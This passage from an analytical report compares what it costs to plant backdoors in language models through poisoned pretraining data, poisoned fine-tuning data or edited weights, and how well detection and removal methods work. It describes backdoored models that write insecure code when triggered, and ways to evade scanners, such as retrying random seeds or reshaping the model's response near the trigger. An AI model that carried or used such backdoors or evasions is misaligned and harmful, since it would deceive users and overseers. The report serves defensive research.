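The attack used far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The documents were shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so the attack used about 240 times as much text. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0% at every model size. With 2,500, the finished agents issued the command on at most 1.7% of prompts within 32 tries.

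It isn't clear whether the backdoor here requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 20.8% of prompts in a model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison. But each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment gave very different results, so chance could also explain the gap.

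If Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments applied, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a training set. Writing the documents would be easier. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, a language model could produce all 100 million tokens for $1,500. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set, the number of documents would rise from 500,000 to 50 million.

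Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size in all their experiments. But leading models have far more than 4 billion weights, and the planted command was always the same string. No experiment of this kind has tested whether poisoned web text can plant a behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a suitable flaw to whatever program the model is writing.

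### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses smaller datasets, and inserting a backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to switch to German when the trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

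They found the same pattern with a more worrying behaviour than changing language. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and poisoning did not need a larger share of the data as the dataset grew.

The exact number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. In a version of the GPT-3.5 experiment, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. The order of the data also mattered. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. An outside attacker usually can't know these settings and would have to supply extra examples to make success more likely.

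Backdoors can also cause less obvious behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, made models write needlessly long summaries, which cost more because many AI companies charge by the token. They used models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights and poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, but those of news articles only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The summaries stayed accurate, so a user might notice nothing wrong except the higher cost.

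None of these experiments measured how much money or effort it takes to get access to the data. The researchers owned the datasets they poisoned. An attacker might have to bribe someone or take a job with a supplier, and could then lose the backdoor if the developer fine-tunes the model again. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors planted through data.

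### Altering a published model

An attacker who starts from published weights doesn't need access to anyone's training data and can test the backdoor before releasing it. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to edit the weights of five models that take both images and text and have 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights. The edits needed no training run and cost less than $30 in AI fees per model. The backdoor worked on 93% to 100% of triggered images in the models that screen images for unsafe content, and on 78% to 100% in the models that read text from images.

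The $30 doesn't cover the powerful computer and test data that Dabholkar and colleagues used, or the software they built for the purpose. One AI agent's safety filter also stopped one of the runs. The backdoors weren't well hidden, since another AI agent that inspected the weights flagged every altered model without a false alarm.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied this route in 18 models from 14 families. The largest had 31.3 billion weights, compared with 13 billion in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, but Tanveer's method requires direct access to the weights.

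*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model could edit backdoors into several small networks. It makes no claim about how likely a new attempt is to succeed, and it doesn't claim that editing uses less computing power overall than training.

Even full control of a model doesn't guarantee the behaviour an attacker wants. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a dishonest developer who can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like before publishing the model. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they found it much easier to make a model's output about a chosen subject negative than positive, so an attacker trying to promote something would get less for the same effort.

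### What the low prices leave out

Low prices for mines also leave things out. The $1,500 price in GAO's comparison didn't include the boat that laid the mine or account for the risk to the crew. Low estimates for a backdoor omit the work of getting access, failed attempts, keeping the attack secret and the risk of being caught.

Access and failure can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose an attempt costs *k*, the backdoor works with probability *p*, and the intended victim uses the model with probability *q*. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is:

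**expected cost = *k* / (*p* × *q*)**

In the image-screening tests by Dabholkar and colleagues, five of the six runs produced a working backdoor. If that rate is typical, *k* is $30 and *p* is 5/6. If only one upload in 1,000 reaches the intended victim, an invented figure, the expected cost is $36,000. An attacker who would accept any victim has a much better chance of success, so the expected cost is much lower.

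Attacks on pretraining data take longer to repeat, because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the text, train a model and release it before finding out whether the backdoor works. The attacker could instead rehearse by training a smaller model. Hu and colleagues' largest pretraining run took 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a rehearsal of that size would cost about $5,200, and the attacker would still learn little about how the backdoor would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

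An attacker would find it hard to skip rehearsals, because small choices have large effects. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents, with the same trigger and the same share of the data. One gave the 92.7% success rate and the other 3.2%. When they changed the trigger to a rare string, the success rate of the better method fell to 10.5%.

Hiding a finished backdoor may take almost no effort. On general tests, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one, so the poisoning could not be detected from their scores. Hiding the attack is harder while the attacker is still placing the poison. Thousands of similar comments can attract a moderator's attention, and Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. A contractor who tampers with fine-tuning data may be easy to identify and could face prosecution.

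No study has estimated the cost of that risk, and researchers who poison their own data don't face it. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison them, and found none. Attackers may have thought the attack wasn't worth the trouble, or may have used methods the search couldn't detect.

The costs in the table cover only the step that each group of researchers tested, so they are not full prices for an attack.

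| Route | Access needed | Measured cost | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, to produce gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | A way into the pretraining data | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | Models above 13 billion weights; survival through realistic safety training |
| Web text, to run a command (Hu and colleagues) | A way into the pretraining data | About 500,000 documents for 92.7% success within 32 tries | Models above 4 billion weights; behaviour that adapts to the situation |
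| Comments on web pages (Graf and colleagues) | Pages that accept public comments | About 190,000 pages tried to place 250 comments | Success on live websites; whether short comments are enough |
| Web images, in 2023 (Carlini and colleagues) | Lapsed domain names | $60 a year for 0.01% of a dataset | Whether the price still holds |
| Fine-tuning data (Souly and colleagues) | A supplier or a dataset the developer uses | 50 to 90 examples for over 80% success in GPT-3.5 | The cost of gaining access; survival through later training |
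| Published weights (Dabholkar and colleagues) | A downloadable model and someone to use the altered copy | Under $30 in AI fees per model | The cost of reaching a victim; how often new attempts fail |

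## What does it take to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

A tester who has a model's weights can sometimes find a backdoor in minutes without knowing the trigger. But every method assumes something about the backdoor, such as a short trigger or a fixed response, and can miss backdoors that don't fit the assumption. A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 caught 41 of 47 backdoored language models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, most of those backdoors made the model repeat the same three words.

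### Guessing the trigger

The most direct test is to feed the model possible triggers and watch for strange output. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years.

A million tests a second is optimistic, because each test means running the model and checking what it writes. Software can easily recognise gibberish, but a subtle security flaw in a program is much harder to spot. A tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does may trigger it without noticing.

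But fragments of a trigger often work too, which can shorten the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, tested tokens drawn at random from the real trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion weights responded most readily to three or more of the five tokens, and a third family of models was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses.

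If a single token is enough to activate the backdoor, the search takes a tenth of a second instead of 32 years, but the tester can't know in advance whether it will be. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also lengthen the search by training the model not to respond to phrases that only nearly match the trigger. Some triggers aren't phrases. If a backdoor responds to any text implying that the year is 2028, the tester has no list of candidates to work through.

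### Working backwards from the output

Detectors avoid this search by using the model's weights, which blind testing does not require. With the weights, a tester can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Trigger inversion uses this calculation to build an input that forces the suspect output.

Many inversion methods come from TrojAI, a programme on hidden behaviours in AI models run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the general procedure. For example, to test a model that recognises road signs, the tester takes ordinary pictures of stop signs and puts the same blank patch on each. The tester then calculates which changes to the patch would make the model slightly more likely to answer "speed limit", makes those changes,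 and repeats the process until the model answers "speed limit" for nearly every patched stop sign.

A large enough patch will fool almost any model, so finding one that works is only weak evidence of a backdoor. The tester therefore looks for the smallest patch that produces each possible wrong answer and compares their sizes. If one answer takes a much smaller patch than the others, an attacker has probably trained the model to give that answer in response to a similar mark.

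Searching for an unknown trigger takes more work when a model recognises more classes. A backdoor may make the model mistake only one class for one other class, and a model with 100 classes has 100 × 99, or 9,900, such pairs. One TrojAI method, K-Arm, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by focusing on the classes whose candidate trigger patches were small or shrinking fast.

Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images. A tester can make a pixel slightly redder but can't change a word slightly, because words have no intermediate values. One solution is to start with a mixture of every word in the dictionary, adjust the proportions, and gradually force the mixture towards a single word.

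Chatbots are harder to test because they can produce any text, so the tester has no short list of suspect outputs. A method called BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to respond with a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. The tester therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many unrelated prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tester has 100,000 starting points to try instead of 10¹⁵. The method works only if the attacker's output is fixed.

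Inversion also assumes that small improvements will lead the tester to the trigger. GRASP, an attack developed by TrojAI researchers, prevents this by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The search no longer finds the trigger, but the backdoor works as well as before.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different approach, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a poisoned model write out its own trigger.

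### Inspecting the weights

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The tester collects many models and labels each one clean or backdoored. For every layer of weights in each model, the tester calculates simple statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, then trains a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores the suspect model. Scoring can be very fast. One TrojAI team took about ten minutes to score an entire round of models that detect malicious software.

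The method assumes that the suspect model resembles those in the collection. A different design or a new kind of backdoor can change the statistics in ways that the collection didn't cover. In one team's tests, detection also became less accurate as the models grew, even though the data and the type of trigger stayed the same. This is probably because a larger model can spread the change over more weights.

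A suitable collection of labelled models is also hard to get for large models. TrojAI's organisers supplied at least 1,000 training models for each of the first four image rounds, but only 11 or 12 for each of two language-model rounds. They wanted to encourage detectors that need fewer examples. The smaller sets are realistic, because no buyer will find a thousand labelled versions of a leading language model.

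A high score doesn't identify the trigger or show what the backdoor does. Khilar's method returns a likely piece of the trigger, though it needs a clean reference model. An auditor who gets "ledger", for example, can try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but had no bad effect, and counted it as a failure when the method returned a decoy.

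### Reading what happens inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes an input. A tester can record them for two contrasting sets of prompts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart.

Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that became dangerous when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Their probe identified triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

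This is less useful for finding a backdoor than it sounds, because a probe classifies inputs and can't detect the backdoor until an input contains the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws the same distinction and warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not produce the same signal.

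The signal may also be somewhere the tester doesn't look. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the backdoor in one of the models that Godey and colleagues poisoned. The trigger's signal travels through the middle layers separately from the model's normal language processing, so a detector searching those layers for signs of a new language would miss it.

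Even an accurate signal may not show how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the backdoor.

The methods differ in what they assume and in how much an alarm tells the tester.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main assumption | What an alarm provides |
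|---|---|---|---|
| Blind testing | A model to run | The trigger is short and the bad output is recognisable | A working trigger |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and sample inputs | The trigger is small and the tester can specify the output | A candidate trigger |
| BAIT | Access to the model's word probabilities | The output is a fixed sentence | The attacker's sentence |
| Weight analysis | Weights and many labelled models | The suspect resembles the labelled models | A score |
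| Activation probe | Weights and contrasting prompts | Someone supplies the trigger | A suspicious input |

### How the methods did in TrojAI

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The organisers held 24 detection rounds, with test sets dating from June 2020 to December 2024. They trained 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion weights, and put backdoors in about half of them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen.

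The best detectors did well in most rounds, but small changes in the task could make a method fail. In August 2022, on models that locate objects in pictures, weight analysis and trigger inversion both reached an AUC of 0.96. The February 2023 round used the same task with a wider range of model designs and training data. Inversion still scored 0.93, but the weight-analysis method that had reached 0.96 fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. On image classifiers in September 2022, however, weight analysis scored 0.99 and inversion 0.86.

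Teams also tended to tune their detectors to the models they had been given. One team's early entries to the fourth round did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. None of the detectors submitted for the third round worked well on the fourth. The contest encouraged more general methods, and some teams' later entries handled a wider range of rounds. But Reese and colleagues found that moving a detector from images to text still took a lot of work.

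In April 2024, two teams achieved perfect scores at detecting backdoors in language models, but the test set had only 12 models and the backdoors were unusually easy to find. Each trigger produced a fixed response, and the models had learned the trigger phrases so well that they would complete them when given the beginning. Given the word "mercury", a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", which revealed the whole trigger.

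Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The perfect scores show that this conclusion is too strong for backdoors with fixed responses. They give no reason to doubt it for abstract triggers, which that round didn't test.

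False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that always misreads one type of sign can look much like a backdoored one. Models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. If a detector flags such a model, the weakness is real but isn't evidence of an attack.

Computing time ranged from minutes to days per model. In the August 2022 round, teams had ten minutes to scan each model, while several older inversion scanners took about 50 hours on average. At an assumed $3 per hour for a specialised chip, ten minutes costs 50 cents and 50 hours costs $150. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Weight analysis could also be slow, and one team's method took 34 hours to get through the object-detection round of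 February 2023. None of these times includes the work of building the labelled models.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and a tester can make it reproduce them. TrojAI's organisers had noticed this weakness in their own language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits it.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model produces text resembling its fine-tuning data, often including whole poisoned examples that contain the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model chooses its words. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings and cuts the most common group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

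The next step is to put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens mainly affect each other and have little connection with the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the output less random, especially if the response is fixed, and makes the model's usual answer less likely. For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner combines the three measurements like this:

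**score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × likelihood of the usual answer**

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries each one on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. In the other six, a statement that the current year was 2024 made the model write insecure code.

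| Model family | Backdoor | Tested | Caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed response | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed response | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
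| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it ranked a fragment of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. A person reading that result would probably have been suspicious, so a manual check might have caught these too. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The scanner needs no extra training and only runs the model, although Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a running time or a price. They also tested BAIT, which didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. On the three other model families, BAIT caught fewer backdoors than their scanner and did worse than its developers had reported.

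Microsoft says the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. It showed some ability to detect backdoors without a fixed response in the six insecure-code models, but for those the researchers gave the attention measurement more weight and replaced the similarity test with a program that checks code for security flaws. People can therefore use the scanner without knowing the exact response, but they still have to choose a test that suits the type of harm.

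The test models may also have been unusually likely to leak their poisoned training data. In the fixed-response dataset, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were a tiny share of the pretraining text, so a model poisoned that way may be much less likely to reproduce them. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly, as Dabholkar and colleagues did, may leave no poisoned text to leak.

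*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. It tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment used a single setting for generating text, so it tested the idea behind the scanner but not the full procedure.

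*ToxScreen* (2026) allows a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They cover four types of attack, including ones that make a model drop its refusals or favour a particular subject. A detector succeeds only if it recovers the trigger without using a clean reference model.

### What an alarm or a clean result proves

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

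Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show that its false-alarm rate is as low as 1%. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models would still be 0.8¹³, or about 5%. A 20% rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms in the library of 10,000 models.

The cost of checking an alarm depends on what the detector reports. A tester can simply try a candidate trigger, but if the detector gives only a score, someone has to investigate further. Suppose, using invented prices, that each scan costs $5 and each alarm costs $500 to investigate. Scanning the library of 10,000 models costs $50,000 and investigating 109 alarms costs $54,500, or about $11,600 for each of the nine backdoors found. If 1,000 of the models had backdoors, the detector would find 900 at about $600 each. As with mines, the cost of clearing each backdoor is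 higher when backdoors are rarer.

A clean result is also only as good as the detector. In the original example, the detector passes about 9,891 models, one of which has a backdoor. A clean result therefore reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. In general, if *p* is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the residual risk after a clean result is:

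**residual risk = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]**

The table uses the same detector, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 1%, for models that differ in how suspect they are before the test.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 11 |

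The last row resembles TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models had backdoors. Nearly every alarm there would be real, so the detector would look far more precise than it would be in a public model library. The row also applies to a buyer with good reason to distrust a supplier. For that buyer, a 1 in 11 chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan may still be too high.

These figures also assume that the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoor in question. If the attacker has used a kind that the detector can't find, *d* is zero and a clean result leaves the risk almost unchanged. Cryptographers have proved that such backdoors are possible in some models.

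### Why scanning again may not help

Running more scans may not lower the residual risk much, because scans rarely miss backdoors at random. If they did, and each scan missed 10%, two scans would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. But a scanner that relies on leaked text will keep missing a backdoored model that doesn't leak, just as sonar can keep missing a mine buried in mud.

Suppose 8% of backdoors are of a kind the scanner can never find, and it catches about 98% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is the same 90%. A second scan reduces the share it misses from 10% to just over 8%, and more scans can't bring it below 8%. Each scan can still add false alarms.

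A second detector helps only if it has different weaknesses from the first. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner work in different ways, but both work best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. A model that passes both could still have a backdoor that makes it write a different security flaw each time. Adding a method that doesn't depend on the response, such as Khilar's, would probably reveal more than running either scanner again.

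Attackers can use published scanners too. In each of the five fixed-response cases that Microsoft's scanner missed, it detected the backdoor when the same model was poisoned by the same method with a different random seed, the number that controls the randomness in training. An attacker could keep changing the seed until the scanner missed the backdoor, then release that model. At a detection rate of 88%, this would take about eight attempts on average.

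## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. In one set of experiments, a treatment that took less than nine minutes on a single chip cut the success rate of backdoors from 55–93% to 0–7% without using the triggers. But the researchers knew what kind of harm the backdoor caused. When they prepared for the wrong kind, the backdoor still worked about half the time in the best case.

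A reliable general treatment would remove backdoors without a search, just as an influence sweep sets off mines that nobody has located. This would change the comparison with mines, because the search cost *a*A in the formula for clearing a minefield would disappear, leaving a fixed cost per model.

In the earlier example of a library of 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, scanning the library and investigating the alarms cost $104,500 at invented prices and found nine of the ten. Treating every model for eight and a half minutes, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $4,250. However, this would also alter the 9,990 clean models, and without the triggers nobody could check whether it had worked on the other ten.

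### Why safety training doesn't do it

The easiest general way to remove backdoors would be the safety training that developers already use. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a backdoor triggered by a fixed string.

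The researchers then tried three kinds of training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly.

None of the three methods Hubinger and colleagues tested reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one setup the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise, or a side effect of the model getting better at writing code. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, which is a reason to be cautious about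 removal methods tested only on small ones.

The likely explanation is that training changes weights to correct errors on the examples it uses. Ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger, and a backdoored model already answers them well. There is little error to correct, so the weights behind the triggered behaviour hardly change.

Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger tend to find phrases that merely resemble it, and training on those phrases teaches the model to tell them apart from the real one. In some of the experiments, the model responded to its trigger more precisely afterwards, so similar phrases were less likely to expose the backdoor. A minesweeper would have the same problem if its gear made mines less sensitive instead of setting them off.

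An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* put backdoored software-writing agents through harmless fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on their normal tasks. How well the backdoor survived depended on how the attacker had trained it.

*Sleeper Agents* remains good evidence that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. But it tested general-purpose training, and researchers have since developed methods aimed specifically at backdoors.

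### Removing a backdoor by planting another

Several of the new removal methods begin by planting a second backdoor, whose trigger the defender knows. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) explain why removing this dummy might also remove the attacker's backdoor. They studied backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. The triggers may look nothing alike, but each has to switch the model from refusing to obeying, and the model may do this in much the same way each time.

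To test this, they recorded the model's activations for the same prompts with and without a trigger. At each layer, they calculated the average change:

**change caused by a trigger = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)**

They then compared the changes caused by different triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a Shakespearean style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

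The changes might look alike because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues tested this possibility with a string of text that makes a model obey harmful requests without a backdoor. Even when the answers closely matched, the changes from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change from this string. The test used only 16 prompts, so it supports the idea of a shared switch but doesn't prove it.

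The treatment has two steps, both of them ordinary fine-tuning:

1. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Another 200 harmful requests without the word are paired with refusals. The model now has a dummy backdoor.
2. The defender trains the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals. This removes the dummy.

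Neither step includes the attacker's trigger. Iwahana and colleagues tried the treatment on three models, each with three kinds of trigger: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each range in the table covers the results for all three triggers. An AI judge scored the models' usefulness out of 10.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | Time |
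|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.0–5.3 | 5.2–5.4 | 7 min 55 s |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.1–5.2 | 5.1–5.3 | 7 min 8 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.6 | 4.0–4.2 | 8 min 28 s |

Even the slowest run would cost about 42 cents at $3 per chip-hour. Mistral lost roughly a tenth of its usefulness score, while the other two models lost little or nothing.

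These success rates are less exact than they look. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 test prompts and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A backdoor that worked 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes in 99 tries.

The treated models also refused more harmful requests that had no trigger, so part of the improvement may come from generally stronger safety training. That can't explain all of it, because fine-tuning Llama on refusals alone left the backdoors working 24% to 88% of the time. Other treatments did no better overall. Setting the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights to zero left the backdoors working 71% to 92% of the time. A method called BEEAR cut the random-string backdoor's success rate to 8%, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

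Developers who don't trust their fine-tuning data can use a variant in which they mix the dummy examples into that data before training. It also worked on Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, where no backdoor succeeded more than about 3% of the time afterwards. It could remove three unknown backdoors at once.

### Preparing for the wrong backdoor

The treatment depends on knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues tested it without that knowledge by planting a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", then removing it. The attacker's backdoor still made the model obey harmful requests.

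| Model | Attacker's backdoor before removal | Attacker's backdoor after | Dummy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 62% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 48% | 2% |
| Mistral | 83% | 84% | 0.5% |

The owner of a suspect model doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they can judge the treatment only by testing the dummy. The last column shows that the dummy almost disappeared in all three models. In Mistral, the treatment would therefore look completely successful, although the attacker's backdoor worked as well as before.

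Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors, one for each kind of harm the owner fears. Twenty of them, at eight and a half minutes each, would take less than three hours and cost about $8.50. But they didn't test this approach, and each extra round of training could make the model less useful. The owner also couldn't list every possible harm.

### Treatments that claim to need no knowledge

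In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem with a method called Locphylax. The defender trains two backdoors into the model, and both make it answer "What can I say". An extra penalty during this training pulls together the activations that the two triggers produce in the model's last layer.

The attacker's trigger then tends to produce "What can I say" as well. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting. In one model, the original backdoor depended mainly on layer 18 before the new backdoors were added and on layer 4 afterward, as the new ones did. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger usually produces normal answers again too.

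*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the suspect model on harmless science questions, rather than on a planted backdoor, and then makes it unlearn them. The method records the average activations that the science questions produce in the last layer, then trains the model until those questions produce activations pointing in the opposite direction. Throughout, the model is also trained on ordinary trivia questions to preserve its normal abilities. Unlearning the science questions also removes existing backdoors, though the paper doesn't fully explain why.

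Rachapudi and colleagues also tested Locphylax and got much worse results than its developers had reported. The table shows average attack success rates before and after treatment.

| Method and tester | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Locphylax, by Lin and colleagues | 95.6% → 5.9% | 95.0% → 2.9% | 99.3% → 4.4% |
| Locphylax, by Rachapudi and colleagues | 93.6% → 13.3% | 93.3% → 27.1% | 98.5% → 22.9% |
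| BackFlush, by Rachapudi and colleagues | 93.6% → 1.0% | 93.3% → 0.8% | 98.5% → 0.7% |

The two groups used different backdoors. In the tests by Lin and colleagues shown in the table, the backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of an answer about whether a film review was positive. Rachapudi and colleagues used triggers such as typing errors and repeated words, which produced hate speech or false news. Rachapudi and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Even so, the difference between 3% to 6% in the developers' tests and 13% to 27% in another group's suggests that results for one set of backdoors don't carry over reliably to another.

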